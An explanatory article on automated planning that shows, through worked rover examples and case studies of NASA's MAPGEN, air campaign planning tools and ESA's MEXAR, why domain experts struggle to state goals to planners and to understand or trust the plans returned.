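# Why experts question automated mission plans: stating goals to a planner and understanding the plan it returns

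## What does an automated planner need from a person, and what does it give back?

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence. An automated planner is a program that searches for a set of actions, and an order for them, that reaches its goals without breaking its constraints. It also sets times for the actions where the work needs them. A scheduler only chooses times for actions that someone has already fixed. Space agencies, air forces and airlines have tried such software on work that is slow to plan by hand. The people who had to approve the results often changed them, rejected them or left the automatic function unused.

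Those people are domain experts, such as planetary geologists, pilots or staff officers, who know the work but may know little about how a planner arrives at a plan. Their disagreements with its plans begin with the input, because a planner can use only what someone has written down for it.

### What goes in

Many research planners read a formal language called PDDL, which the computer scientist Drew McDermott released in 1998. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) extended it to cover time and numerical quantities such as fuel. One of the two parts of a planner's input in PDDL is the domain model, a formal description of the possible actions with their conditions, effects and costs. In the paper's model of a rover driving between two points, the drive lasts for the travel time between them. The battery must hold enough energy for the whole drive at the start, calculated as the travel time multiplied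 by the rate of use, and the ground between the points must be passable throughout. A real rover uses energy gradually, but the model subtracts it all at the start so that no other action running at the same time can use the same energy.

The other part describes one problem's objects, starting state and goals. A rover's actions stay much the same from day to day, so one domain model can serve many problems. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention that any fact missing from a state counts as false. If nobody lists a clear path between two rocks, the planner works as if there were none.

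Some conditions are hard constraints, which every acceptable plan must meet. Others are preferences, which make one valid plan better than another but which a person would give up if they were too hard to meet or conflicted with something else. *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming* makes the same distinction and warns against writing preferences into the goal, because a plan must satisfy its goal.

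To compare plans that meet different preferences, a planner needs an objective function, a formula for scoring valid plans. In *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, Gerevini and Long chose a simple scheme in which the user attaches a penalty to each preference, and the plan with the lowest total penalty for unmet preferences is best. In their example, three preferences carry penalties of 10, 5 and 1. The planner should return a plan that fails the second and third, which scores 6, over one that fails the first and third, which scores 11.

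Somebody has to supply those numbers, and the choice matters. Fox and Long point out that the same starting state and goals can have entirely different best plans under different objective functions. The formula can refer only to quantities that the domain model tracks. One of their vehicle models tracks fuel but not distance, so nobody can ask for the shortest route until a modeller adds distance to the drive action. If the formula rewards full tanks, a planner may insert refuelling stops that no vehicle needs.

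Fox and Long also kept McDermott's maxim that the language should express "physics, not advice", so the model describes what can happen and leaves out hints on how to plan. This is a sensible rule for software meant to work in many fields, but it leaves no natural place in the domain model for an expert's working habits, such as getting the drive in first. Someone has to restate those habits as goals, constraints or penalties.

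### Ten units of energy and four requests

Suppose a rover has 10 units of energy for the day and its science team has made four requests: a panorama (5 units), a drive to a new rock (6), a spectrometer reading (3) and a set of atmospheric images (3). Any three requests need at least 11 units, so the rover can complete at most two. It has enough energy for five of the six possible pairs, all except the panorama and the drive, which together need 11 units.

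This is an oversubscribed problem, one with more requests than the resources allow. Space missions face such problems all the time. David Smith, in *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, cites the Hubble telescope, the Deep Space Network and Mars rovers as examples. He also observes that most planning systems of the time expected one list of goals and failed unless they could achieve every goal on it. That approach suits rovers poorly. *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Continuous Resources in Stochastic Domains* (2014) also describes scientists submitting a set of goals of which usually only a subset is feasible.

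*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) defines such a task as a tuple (*V*, *A*, *c*, *I*, *G*-hard, *G*-soft, *b*). *V* is the set of variables that describe the world (where the rover is, which requests it has completed), *A* is the set of actions, *c* gives the cost of each action, and *I* is the initial state. *G*-hard is the set of goals a plan must reach, *G*-soft is the set it may miss, and *b* is the limit on total cost. For the rover, *c* takes the values 5, 6, 3 and 3, *b* is 10, and all four requests can belong to *G*-soft. The tuple deliberately leaves out how much each soft goal is worth, because the paper studies how the goals depend on one another. But a planner that must return a single plan needs some rule for choosing it, and a person has to provide that rule.

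Each row of this table keeps the rover, the requests and the energy the same and changes only the instruction.

| Instruction | Best plan |
|---|---|
| All four requests are compulsory | None exists |
| Complete as many requests as possible | Any of the five pairs that fit |
| Complete as many as possible and, among equals, use the least energy | Spectrometer reading and images |
| The drive is compulsory; then complete as many as possible | Drive with the spectrometer reading, or drive with the images |
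| Penalty of 5 for leaving out the drive, 1 for each other request | The same two pairs, at a penalty of 2 against 6 for the other three |
| Use as little energy as possible, nothing compulsory | Do nothing all day |

Suppose the team mainly wants to drive to the new rock and considers the other requests useful extras, but whoever set up the planner gave it the second instruction in the table. Five plans tie at two requests each, and the planner returns the one with the spectrometer reading and the images. This plan is valid because it uses 6 of the 10 units, and it is optimal by the planner's measure because no plan completes three requests. The geologist who reads it will still object because it leaves out the drive.

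One way round this is to drop a plan only if another plan achieves all its goals and more, and to return the rest. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) recommends this when the planner has no information about which combination of soft goals the user prefers. For the rover, that leaves exactly the five pairs, which a person can read in a few seconds. With dozens of requests, the list could easily become too long to be much use.

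The example is also simpler than real rover work, because each request uses a fixed amount of energy. In one of Smith's cases, a rover has eight units of energy. If it began each request from its starting point, it would need 7 units to sample the first rock, 5 to image that rock and 5 to image a second rock. Any two of these figures add up to more than eight, but the rover can complete two requests because it makes the first drive only once. A common shortcut is to take requests in order of priority and keep each one that still fits. Smith thinks this is reasonable when the resources a request needs don't depend on the order of the work, but for a rover they do.

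### From search to printed plan

With four requests, a planner could try every possibility. One common method is to search forward from the starting state. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes a planner that works this way. The rover can start with any of four actions, which would leave it with 5, 4, 7 and 7 units respectively. After the panorama, it can still manage either of the 3-unit requests but not the drive. After the spectrometer reading, it can do any one of the other three. Continuing this way gives ten two-step sequences, because there are five possible pairs and each can be done in either order. Twenty requests would have more than a million subsets, even ignoring order and timing.

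Planners therefore make a quick estimate, called a heuristic, of how far each state is from the goal, usually by using a simplified version of the problem, and explore the most promising states first. Fast Downward computes its heuristic by ignoring some of the conditions on actions and solving small fragments of the problem. Helmert notes that the full problem is PSPACE-complete even when it has a tidy hierarchical structure, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Some planners return a valid plan that may not be the best one. Fox and Long mention planners that ignore the objective function during the search and use it only to score the finished plan.

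People probably plan differently. Helmert's example is a delivery problem with parcels, cars that stay within their own cities and a truck that runs between cities. A person sees at once that a parcel bound for another city has to go by truck, plans the loading and unloading accordingly, and leaves the routes for later. Fast Downward uses the same structure in its estimates, but its search still moves through individual states of the world.

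The planner returns a list of timed actions. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) includes an example for two rovers. It has twelve lines, each giving a start time, an action, the rover and places involved, and a duration. Both rovers start driving at time zero, and the whole plan lasts about 53 time units. A patient reader can follow what each rover will do, but the list doesn't include the reasons for these actions or the other plans that the search did not choose.

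### Two breakdowns

The list for the four-request rover would have two lines, and there are two separate problems behind them. Everybody in the room knew that the drive came first, but nobody gave the planner this priority as a compulsory goal or a penalty. The team also never learned why the planner chose the pair it did. Five pairs tied, and something as minor as the order in which the search tried the actions may have decided which one it returned.

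Fouilhé and colleagues deliberately built the first of these gaps into an experiment. Participants had a value for each goal but the planner did not, so it could determine which goals were compatible but not which were worth achieving. In real work, people may not have these values at first either. Smith (2012), in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, argues that mission scientists start the day without a clear idea of what is achievable, what their goals should be or how much each is worth, and work these out by looking at options. If he is right, they cannot give the planner all of this information at the start, which is one argument for mixed-initiative planning, in which person and software both add to and change the same plan.

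Smith lists questions that scientists would want to ask about a plan, including why it leaves out a particular goal. A record of the planner's search would not answer that question. Many planners choose actions that reduce a heuristic estimate of the distance to the goal, and Fox and colleagues consider even that the wrong way to explain a choice to a person.

Each breakdown makes the other harder to find. The drive would have fit alongside either of the 3-unit requests, but the geologist may well conclude that it didn't fit, because it needs 6 units and the plan leaves only 4 unused. The planner could also have returned the same two lines if the domain model overstated the drive's requirement as 11 units, or if someone had entered a hard constraint against driving that day. Her obvious remedy is to put a heavy penalty on leaving out the drive, but this works only if the problem was a missing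 priority. It has no effect if the requirement was wrong or someone forgot about the constraint. She needs to know why the planner left out the drive before she can tell what to correct.

A missing instruction can also make the planner's explanation confusing. Suppose the software did explain that this plan completes two requests and no plan completes more. That is true, but it doesn't help someone who takes the drive's priority for granted. She will probably suspect a faulty search, although the search worked correctly and the error was in the instructions. If the planner had broken the tie differently and returned the drive with the spectrometer reading, the team would have approved the plan and not noticed the missing instruction until some later day.

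### Who answers for the plan

This matters more because the experts have to take responsibility for the plan or carry it out. In rover operations they are scientists from several fields and engineers who specialise in the instruments, the driving or the power supply. In the military they are staff officers who prepare courses of action, which are candidate plans offered to a commander. They often have knowledge that the domain model lacks. Smith points out that a rover's battery charge, its position and the energy an action will use are all uncertain, so an engineer who has studied the terrain may have good reason to doubt the figure of 6 units for a drive.

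US law assigns this responsibility for airline flights. Under *Responsibility for dispatch release*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), the pilot in command and the flight dispatcher, who plans and follows the flight from the ground, sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely. For domestic flights, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) makes them jointly responsible for preflight planning. It also makes the dispatcher responsible for cancelling or redispatching a flight if either of them thinks it cannot operate safely as planned. A dispatcher who signs off a route from flight-planning software is therefore vouching for it personally, whatever score the software gave it. Other objectives, such as keeping to schedule, also put pressure on these decisions. An FAA advisory circular records that US accident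 investigators wanted airlines to stop suggesting that flights continue for the sake of the schedule.

On the International Space Station, astronauts carry out plans that other people made. Smith remarks that astronauts have little patience with stupid or plainly inefficient plans and may want to ask questions of their own. They may also reorder the steps, combine tasks or use different resources, and any software that replans during the day has to account for those changes.

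## What happened when experts were given plans made by a machine?

NASA landed two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, on Mars in January 2004. Staff on Earth used MAPGEN, an automated planner from NASA's Ames Research Center, to help plan the rovers' work each day. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes which MAPGEN functions the staff used and which they avoided. The paper is an insider's account, since its authors developed MAPGEN, but few studies of planning software cover a live mission on which experts needed a usable plan every day.

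### A new plan every Martian day

During the main part of the mission, the ground staff had 19.5 hours of each Martian day (about 24 hours and 40 minutes) to study the latest data, decide what to do next and prepare the rover's commands. The scientists had only rough guidance on power and other resources when they made their requests. The mission encouraged them to request more than the rover could do each day, so that none of its capacity would go to waste.

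A staff member called the Tactical Activity Planner, or TAP, then used MAPGEN to combine these requests with engineering work, such as testing a heater, into a detailed, timed plan. The plan had to stay within the rover's resources and obey the flight rules for operating the rover and its instruments safely. Spacecraft teams had traditionally done this job by hand, with software that mainly simulated a plan and flagged broken rules.

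The TAP then presented the finished plan at an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised it and, ideally, accepted it with minor changes. Work on the rover's low-level commands could start only after the plan was accepted. The TAP had to understand the plan, defend it and sign off on its validity. If a scientist asked why her panorama was missing, the TAP would have needed a better explanation than that the software had left it out.

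This meeting shaped the design of MAPGEN. Traditionally, an operator loads the goals, presses a button and waits for a complete plan. Early user tests suggested that operators would struggle to analyse such a plan, especially in the time they had, and that TAPs preferred to build a plan in small pieces they could follow. Bresina and colleagues also doubted that they could write down everything that makes a rover plan good. The scientists had views on which cuts would hurt least, and other staff cared about the pattern of power use over the day and how hard it would be to turn the plan into commands. So the developers chose a mixed-initiative design, in which the TAP directed the work and judged the results while the software enforced the constraints.

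### Moving activities around

The mission required the developers to keep APGEN, an existing plan editor from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. APGEN held a list of activities, each at a fixed time, and simulated their effect on the rover's resources. It could show that a plan broke a limit but could not help anyone repair it. MAPGEN connected this editor to EUROPA, a constraint-based planning program. The developers added a separate tool for entering each day's scientific requirements, such as a requirement that two measurements take place within ten minutes of each other.

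EUROPA treats the start and end of each activity as unknowns with limits on the gaps between them. Suppose a measurement with the rover's arm takes an hour and cannot start before 10:00. An image must start at least 30 minutes after the measurement ends and no later than 14:00. The measurement can then start at any time from 10:00 to 12:30, and the image at any time from 11:30 to 14:00, provided there are still at least 30 minutes between them. A computer can quickly calculate such ranges or determine that no times will work. The TAP's screen showed only one of the valid plans, with the measurement at 10:00 and the image at 11:30.

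This made activities easy to move. If the TAP dragged the measurement to 11:00, MAPGEN would shift the image to 12:30 to keep the gap. She could not drag the measurement past 12:30. Bresina and colleagues call this a constrained move.

Some flight rules can't be expressed as a single limit on the gap between two activities. For example, the arm must not move while the rover is driving, so either the drive or the arm work has to come first. EUROPA picked an order and added it to the plan as another constraint. The paper calls these choices arbitrary because the rule allows either order. They also had an odd effect on the screen, where a TAP who dragged the arm work towards a later drive would push the drive later too.

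To swap the two activities, she needed what the developers called a super-move, which suspended such ordering decisions until she had finished. In NASA's copy of the paper, which differs slightly from the other version, Bresina and colleagues describe the super-move as a small piece of replanning. The software removed the activity and everything that belonged to it from the plan. When the TAP dropped the activity at a new time, the planner looked for a valid plan that placed it as close as possible to that time. If the planner found none, it kept the old plan.

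### Why TAPs rarely used "plan everything"

MAPGEN offered three ways to add activities automatically. "Plan everything" left the software to fit in as much science as it could. With "plan selected goals", the TAP picked a group of requests for the software to fit into the current plan. With "place selected goals", the TAP chose an approximate time for a single activity, and the planner searched for a valid plan with the activity as close to that time as possible.

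A complete search could have taken too long for someone waiting at a screen, so the developers limited the search for each activity according to its priority. If the planner reached the limit without finding a place for the activity, it rejected the activity and carried on. This kept MAPGEN responsive, but an observation missing from the plan might still have fitted, so a TAP could not assume that the rover lacked the time or energy for it.

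Bresina and colleagues report that "plan everything" worked well and came close to the maximum possible number of science observations. They give two reasons why users rarely chose it. The plans tended to lack an intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the approval meeting. They were also often worse than they could have been on preferences and other qualities that nobody had included in the domain model or the priorities. The team with the four-request rover had the same two problems.

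Users often chose "plan selected goals" instead. Repeating it until the plan was full gave a result similar to "plan everything", but users found it more intuitive, partly because they could understand and adjust the plan as it grew. A TAP who added observations group by group would know what was already in the plan when she added each group, so she could offer some explanation to a scientist whose request did not fit. She also had a complete plan ready at almost any moment, which probably helped when a deadline was near.

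The TAPs avoided "plan everything", but they used the same planner on smaller parts of the problem and ended up with similar plans. That makes it hard to attribute their choice to a general dislike of automation, although the paper gives no figures for how often they used each operation.

### Leaving the rest of the plan alone

Building a plan in pieces helps only if the earlier pieces stay recognisable as new ones are added. Suppose the TAP adds a 25-minute heater warm-up before the 10:00 arm measurement, and the warm-up cannot start before 10:00. The measurement has to move to 10:25 and the image to 11:55. Nothing else needs to move, but an ordinary planner might return a valid plan that reorders the whole afternoon, and the TAP would have to study it all again.

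MAPGEN avoided this with a reference schedule, a record of where each activity was before the latest change. The software displayed the valid plan closest to that record, and used the same record when it had to decide which of two activities should go first. It updated the record after each change, so the TAP's adjustments stayed in the plan unless they broke a constraint or she changed them again.

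The reference schedule did not have to be a valid plan. Users could roughly arrange a day from the requests not yet in the plan, with activities overlapping or in an impossible order, and ask the planner to turn it into a valid plan. Bresina and colleagues considered staying close to the existing plan the key to making the automatic functions feel natural. They don't report comparing MAPGEN with a version that didn't do this, so the claim is their judgement as designers, though a plausible one.

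### No way to ask for "near noon"

Apart from this record of earlier times, TAPs and scientists had few ways to state a preference. They could tell MAPGEN that a spectrometer reading must take place between 10:00 and 15:00, but not that it should be as near 12:00 as possible, so the planner treated 14:50 and noon as equally good.

The same gap affected groups of observations. A scientist could ask for three sets of atmospheric images at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, but could not ask for the widest possible spacing. Images 30 minutes apart would fully satisfy the request, even if they were much less useful for following changes through the day.

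TAPs could work around this by tightening and loosening the hard constraints by hand. For the spectrometer, they might try a window from 11:45 to 12:15, see whether a plan existed and widen the window if it didn't. Bresina and colleagues call this too time-consuming and too primitive. While the narrow window was in force, the software would also treat a mild preference as a requirement and might leave out another observation to meet it.

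Some preferences concerned the plan as a whole. The battery's minimum safe level could be expressed as a hard constraint, but the team also liked to finish the day with more charge than that. By the time the developers wrote the paper, they had started adding preferences about times to MAPGEN's constraint tool and were working on ways to combine them.

### Explanations with hundreds of constraints

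For Bresina and colleagues, the clearest lesson from the mission was the need for better explanations. TAPs especially needed to know why the planner could not do something, such as insert an activity at a particular time or move it past a limit. The authors thought such explanations would also have helped a great deal in training.

MAPGEN did offer one kind of explanation. When constraints clashed, it could show a conflict set, or minimal nogood, which is a minimal group of constraints that cannot all hold together. Removing any one constraint from the group resolves that particular clash.

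Suppose a plan contains a two-hour drive followed by a one-hour arm measurement, and the TAP wants to add an image of the rock after the measurement. The conflict set might read:

1. Nothing can start before 10:00.
2. The drive takes two hours.
3. The measurement comes after the drive.
4. The measurement takes one hour.
5. The image comes after the measurement.
6. The image must start by 12:30.

Together, these would put the image at 13:00 or later, half an hour too late. The easiest fix is to drop line 3, which is there only because the planner had to put the drive and the arm work in some order. With the measurement first, the image could start at 11:00. But line 3 looks just like the others, and the TAP never entered it. She might well ask the scientists to give up the image when she only needed to swap two activities.

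With six lines, she would probably spot this. In real use, the conflict sets could involve hundreds of constraints, partly because of how people worked with MAPGEN. The planner had already arranged the existing activities when the TAP asked for the image. The software then began to enforce the image's constraints on a plan made without them, and these constraints often clashed with ordering decisions from earlier in the session.

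The level of detail made the lists even longer. A drive or a measurement consisted of many smaller activities. The rules against overlap often applied to these, and the length of the whole drive also depended on them. If the drive had forty steps, line 2 could become forty or more constraints. The chain could then continue through other activities in distant parts of the plan before it returned to the image.

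As a result, only the developers used conflict sets while building and changing plans, and they did so to debug the software. TAPs, however, found conflict sets useful when editing constraints. The paper attributes the difference to the complex chains that arose during planning. It probably also helped that TAPs editing constraints were working with conditions that people had chosen and could recognise.

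The developers then looked for ways to compress the lists. Their first step replaced all the parts of an activity with its total length wherever only the length mattered, so that the forty steps would become "the drive takes two hours" again. Next, they merged runs of durations and daily requirements, which the TAP should already know, into single statements. The six lines above would shrink to three:

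- The drive cannot end before 12:00.
- The planner has put the measurement after the drive.
- The measurement must start by 11:30.

This version is shorter, and the planner's own decision is easier to see. On examples from the rover mission, the two steps typically made conflict sets about ten times shorter. A list of 300 constraints would still come to about 30, which is a lot to read before a meeting. A further step could replace a chain that passed through several ordering decisions with one statement about where the planner had placed the activities at its two ends.

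A summary can be as baffling as the list it replaces. Someone might not see why the measurement must start by 11:30, so the authors proposed letting users expand each line for details. They also noted that a plan could contain several conflicts at once. The software might do better to choose the easiest one to understand or to look for a constraint that several conflicts share, but it would first have to find them all, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

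The tenfold figure measures length, and the paper doesn't test whether TAPs understood the shorter versions or found the right repair more often. The compression also covered only requests that conflicted with the plan before the planner had tried a specific time for them. The authors expected similar methods to help when a request failed at the time the TAP had chosen, or failed separately at every possible time.

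### What else the rover staff wanted

Users made several other requests for control over the search. They wanted to tell the planner to leave part of a day unchanged while it repaired the rest. They also sometimes wanted to break a rule temporarily while rearranging a plan. But MAPGEN always kept its underlying plan valid, because EUROPA could not otherwise calculate the ranges for each activity. The developers designed a way to switch constraints off and on again but never got the chance to build it.

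Bresina and colleagues also list questions they thought the system should be able to answer, such as what the team would have to drop in order to drive further, or which parts of a panorama would fit if the whole was too big. Answering them means finding the least painful way to change the plan, whereas a conflict set shows only that some things cannot go together.

The developers could not fix many of these problems during the mission, either because the research was too difficult or because strict controls limited changes to the software. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) reports that ground staff still used MAPGEN to plan the rovers' activities more than two years after the landings, and that lessons from MAPGEN influenced the design of a planning system for NASA's next rover mission, the Mars Science Laboratory.

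Developers have an interest in describing their system as a success, so their praise for MAPGEN deserves some caution. Their report that users avoided its most automatic function is easier to believe, because it reflects poorly on the system. Why users avoided it is less certain. "Plan everything" produced each plan in one large automatic step, and many of the plans also neglected somebody's preferences. It is therefore impossible to tell from the mission whether TAPs would have accepted such plans if the developers had solved only one of these problems.

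### What air campaign planners looked for

Researchers had similar trouble with military planners in the 1990s. An air campaign plan describes what an air force will try to achieve, when and how. *Capturing Assumptions Underlying Planning Decisions*, a paper on a tool for this work, explains that planners start with broad strategic objectives and break them down in layers until each one is assigned to a particular aircraft on a particular mission. Software could produce detailed plans of this kind quickly. The firm Klein Associates tried to find out why planning experts might reject them.

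The researchers worked within the ARPA/Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative, a US military research programme on planning software. They used cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for finding out how skilled people think as they work. Experts may judge a plan in seconds and have trouble explaining how, so researchers using these methods watch them work as well as asking them about it. The team observed joint military exercises, held in-depth interviews and ran a simulation exercise with planning staff at the Pentagon.

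The experts judged qualities such as robustness by operational criteria rather than computational ones. Suppose two plans hit the same targets with the same number of flights, but one sends every refuelling aircraft from a single airfield. A planner whose objective function counts only targets and flights will score them equally. An officer will want to know what happens to the campaign if that airfield closes for a day, and she may reject the plan solely because it depends on one airfield, even though it breaks no constraint.

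A programmer could give the planner a formula for robustness, such as the amount of spare time between missions, but that formula would still not account for the airfield. The officer's judgement depends on which assumptions are likely to fail and how much of the plan would fail with them, and both will vary between campaigns.

Klein Associates used what it had learned to build the Bed-Down Critic, a program named after the military term for stationing forces at their bases. It examined a plan while people were still developing it, pointed out potential problems and vulnerable assumptions, and summarised aspects of the plan's quality. These functions broadly reflect the criteria the researchers had identified. The experts looked for weak points, questioned the plan's assumptions, and considered whether it made tactical and strategic sense as a whole.

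This is a different kind of evidence from the MAPGEN account. The researchers used several settings and focused on the experts' reasoning, so the study is useful for learning what air campaign planners care about, but it is a poor guide to how often they rejected automated plans. When Klein Associates wrote that experts "may" reject such plans, they were giving their reason for doing the study, not reporting a count from it.

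The firm's work is associated with naturalistic decision making, an approach that emphasises how experience lets people assess a situation quickly and act well (Klein, 2008). Researchers who take this approach will tend to treat an expert's objection as knowledge that the software lacks. They will often be right, but interviews cannot show whether the plans experts prefer would do better in a real campaign.

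The planning tool mentioned above offers some support for this general picture. *Capturing Assumptions Underlying Planning Decisions* reports that air campaign planners were wary of automating the whole process, so the tool's designers gave users total control over how to break down each objective. Like the TAPs, these planners seem to have wanted help with parts of a plan while keeping control of the whole.

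### Sending data home from Mars Express

The European Space Agency (ESA) launched its Mars Express probe in June 2003. The probe had to turn either towards Mars to make observations or towards Earth to transmit, so it stored its data on board until it could send them. Its memory was divided into stores of fixed size, and when one filled up, new data overwrote the oldest. For example, if a 100-unit store already held 60 units and the next observation would add 50, the probe had to send at least 10 units to Earth first or lose them.

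Mission planners at ESA had to decide when to send data to Earth from each store, and did much of this by hand in spreadsheets. *User Interaction with an Automated Solver* (Cortellessa, Cesta and colleagues, 2004) describes MEXAR, a program from Italy's National Research Council that took over the calculation. MEXAR had a narrower job than MAPGEN because the scientists and mission planners had already agreed on the observations and their times. It chose transmissions that fitted the memory and the available contact periods, and tried to shorten the delay between the end of each observation and the arrival of all its data on Earth.

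Users were sceptical at the start of the project. The developers attributed this partly to habit, since people who have always made critical decisions by hand have little reason to stop. They also thought users distrust a black box that barely explains its choices and results. According to the developers, the mission planners needed to be able to check that results were correct, express their own preferences, make the final decision and gradually change how they worked.

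MEXAR's designers followed what they called the glass box principle, which meant showing the problem and its solution in terms the user already understood. One side of the screen showed a table with the kind of detail ESA's staff knew from their spreadsheets. The other side showed timelines for the observations and transmissions, and a graph of how full each data store would be, with a line at its maximum capacity. A user could see from the graph whether the solver had kept the data below that line, then look up the exact figures in the table.

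According to the developers, this display helped convince ESA's staff that the solver was working on exactly their problem. Whether it has the right problem is a more basic concern than why it chose one transmission over another. If the software has the wrong size for a data store, even an excellent solution may lose data, and an expert who cannot see the software's assumptions cannot rule this out.

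Users could also choose between two methods for finding a first solution, adjust the settings, use another method to improve the result, and save several versions for comparison. The developers built the screen for comparing versions mainly to show ESA what was possible. If there was too much data for the available contact periods, however, the only remedy was to remove observations. The developers planned to add explanations of such conflicts but had not yet done so.

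To test the design, Cortellessa and colleagues asked people to think aloud while they used it. They could not get real mission planners during development, so they recruited two doctoral students and two research programmers from outside the project, all with experience of planning or scheduling systems. Three of the four had training beforehand. In a session of about an hour, the participants examined a problem, solved it and chose a final solution while an experimenter recorded their comments and actions.

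The participants liked the graphical view and used it to get an overall picture, then went to the table to check their answers or find precise details. They had much more trouble with the solving methods. MEXAR described the methods and their settings poorly or not at all, and the participants became confused and sceptical and picked options at random.

With four participants, the test could find faults in the interface but could not measure how common they would be. None of the four would have had to answer for lost data, so their approval of the displays is weak evidence that a mission planner would rely on MEXAR. Mission planners are more likely to have shared the participants' trouble with the settings. The participants knew about scheduling software and still could not understand the settings, so planners without that background would hardly have done better. The developers reached the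 same conclusion and proposed to describe the choices in plainer terms.

MAPGEN's "place selected goals" also gave the user some control over the search, but a TAP only had to say roughly when an activity should happen, which she understood better than the software did. MEXAR's users nominally had more control, but they had to choose settings for an algorithm and had no good way to choose them.

The developers also report that ESA staff reacted quite positively and liked the idea of handing over boring, repetitive work while keeping the final choice. ESA's operations centre received MEXAR in May 2002, more than a year before the launch, and the developers first submitted the paper to the journal in January 2004, just as the probe was starting its work at Mars. We can therefore learn little from those reactions about how well the software worked in daily use.

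### Comparing the three cases

| Case | What the experts found lacking | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MAPGEN | Plans they could defend at a meeting; a way to state preferences | Developers' observations from a live mission |
| Air campaign planning | Attention to robustness and weak assumptions | Exercises, interviews and a simulation with Pentagon staff |
| Mars Express | A view of what the solver was doing | Developers' account; a test with four people who were not mission planners |

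In each case, the experts complained mainly about something other than broken constraints. The air campaign study mostly concerns the difficulty of stating goals to a planner, since the experts used criteria that the software did not have. The Mars Express account mostly concerns the difficulty of understanding the plan that comes back. Only MAPGEN clearly shows both problems with the same users and the same plans.

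Accounts differ on how much of the resistance came from habit. Cortellessa and colleagues emphasize habit, which is a reasonable explanation for doubts that arose before anyone had used the solver. Habit explains the rover staff's behavior less well, because they had already given up the old way of working and used MAPGEN every day, yet still chose its smaller operations over the large one. They more likely did so because somebody had to explain the plan at the approval meeting to the people whose requests it left out.

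None of these was a controlled trial that gave some experts automated plans, had others plan by hand, and independently measured which plans turned out better. That comparison matters because plans made by people have faults too. *INSPECT*, by Valente, Gil and Swartout, describes a tool that checked air campaign plans after people had drawn up the upper levels by hand. Such plans are complex and keep changing, and in the authors' experience they always contained errors or inconsistencies.

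## Why is it hard to tell a planner what you want?

The rover staff had no way to tell MAPGEN that they wanted a spectrometer reading near noon. A richer input language would solve that problem, but not others. Experts may not realize they have a preference until they see a plan that violates it. Their knowledge may be hard to put into words or spread across several people. They may also not know which facts a planner needs, and so leave out things they would never have to tell a colleague.

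### Wishes the input language can't carry

Smith gives two examples of requests a scientist might make after seeing a draft plan. One is to keep three activities, but do the first before 4pm and the second before the third. The other is to avoid doing two particular activities together in the same plan unless there is energy to spare after all the other primary goals. A specialist might be able to write these as preferences in PDDL3, or rewrite the descriptions of the actions to get the same effect. Smith calls this awkward, and in 2012 he doubted that existing planners could handle the result efficiently.

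The simplest objective function gives each request a weight and adds up the weights of the requests that a plan completes. These weights can express that the drive matters most, or even that it matters more than all the other requests combined, but not that the value of one request depends on another.

Suppose the team with the four-request rover values the drive at 4, the panorama at 3 and the spectrometer reading at 2. The atmospheric images are worth nothing alone, but they add 5 if the spectrometer also runs, because the team can use them to correct the reading for dust. The table compares the value of each pair of requests with three attempts to capture these values by giving each request its own weight.

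| Pair | Real value | Images weighted 0 | Images weighted 5 | Reading and images weighted 5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive and reading | 6 | **6** | 6 | 9 |
| Drive and images | 4 | 4 | **9** | 9 |
| Panorama and reading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Panorama and images | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Reading and images | **7** | 2 | 7 | **10** |

The team wants the last pair, the reading with the images. If the images have a weight of 0, the planner returns the drive with the reading. If they have a weight of 5, it returns the drive with the images, which are useless without the reading. To get the right pair, someone also has to raise the reading's weight above the drive's, although the team values the drive twice as highly as the reading.

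That fix may fail by the next day. If the spectrometer is unavailable and the rover has only 8 units of energy, the planner will choose the panorama and the images, which score 8, over the drive, which scores 4. The team would prefer the drive, because the images are now worthless and the panorama is worth only 3.

A modeller can solve this particular problem by adding a separate preference for completing both the reading and the images, with its own weight of 5, but somebody has to think of doing so. Twenty requests form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Most of these combinations won't matter, but the planner can't identify the ones that do.

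Smith also objects to a common way of scoring oversubscribed problems, which subtracts the resources a plan's actions use from the value of its goals. This works when both are measured in the same units, such as money. If the planner subtracted the drive's 6 units of energy from its value of 4, it would count the drive as a loss, even on a day when the rover had energy to spare.

Some considerations don't come with a number. In *Domain-Specific Criteria to Direct and Evaluate Planning Systems*, Gil, Hoffman and Tate list 39 elements that the US military uses to evaluate courses of action, 23 of which apply to most evacuations of civilians. These elements cover questions such as whether the operation would break a treaty, whether the American people would support it and whether it could adapt if conditions got worse.

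The paper explains how to calculate only five factors, all from logistics. For airports, the method adds up the daily flights that the host country allows and the parking space for aircraft. For communication between units, it rates a plan as good if it uses one location, acceptable if it uses two and bad if it uses three or more, with some allowance for distance. That rule is easy to program but a crude substitute for an officer's judgement. Gil and colleagues chose to concentrate on logistics, so the other factors may also be calculable, though a convincing formula for public support is hard to imagine.

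### Turning several preferences into one score

Even when every preference has a numerical score, someone has to decide how to combine the scores. *Strategies for Global Optimization of Temporal Preferences* (Morris, Morris and colleagues) compares four rules for combining preferences about time. Suppose three scientists each use a 0-to-10 scale to score the possible times for their own observation, and the planner finds three valid plans.

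| Plan | Reading near noon | Images far apart | Panorama in good light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 10 |

The weakest-link rule compares plans only by their lowest score, so Plans A and B tie at 5, even though B is better for two of the scientists and worse for nobody. *Tractable Pareto Optimization of Temporal Preferences* gives this as the reason the rule has limited practical use.

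The Pareto rule rejects a plan if another is at least as good on every preference and better on at least one. It removes A but leaves both B and C. The utilitarian rule selects the plan with the highest total score. The totals for A, B and C are 15, 18 and 22, so it selects C, even though the scientist who wanted her reading near noon might then get it at 14:50.

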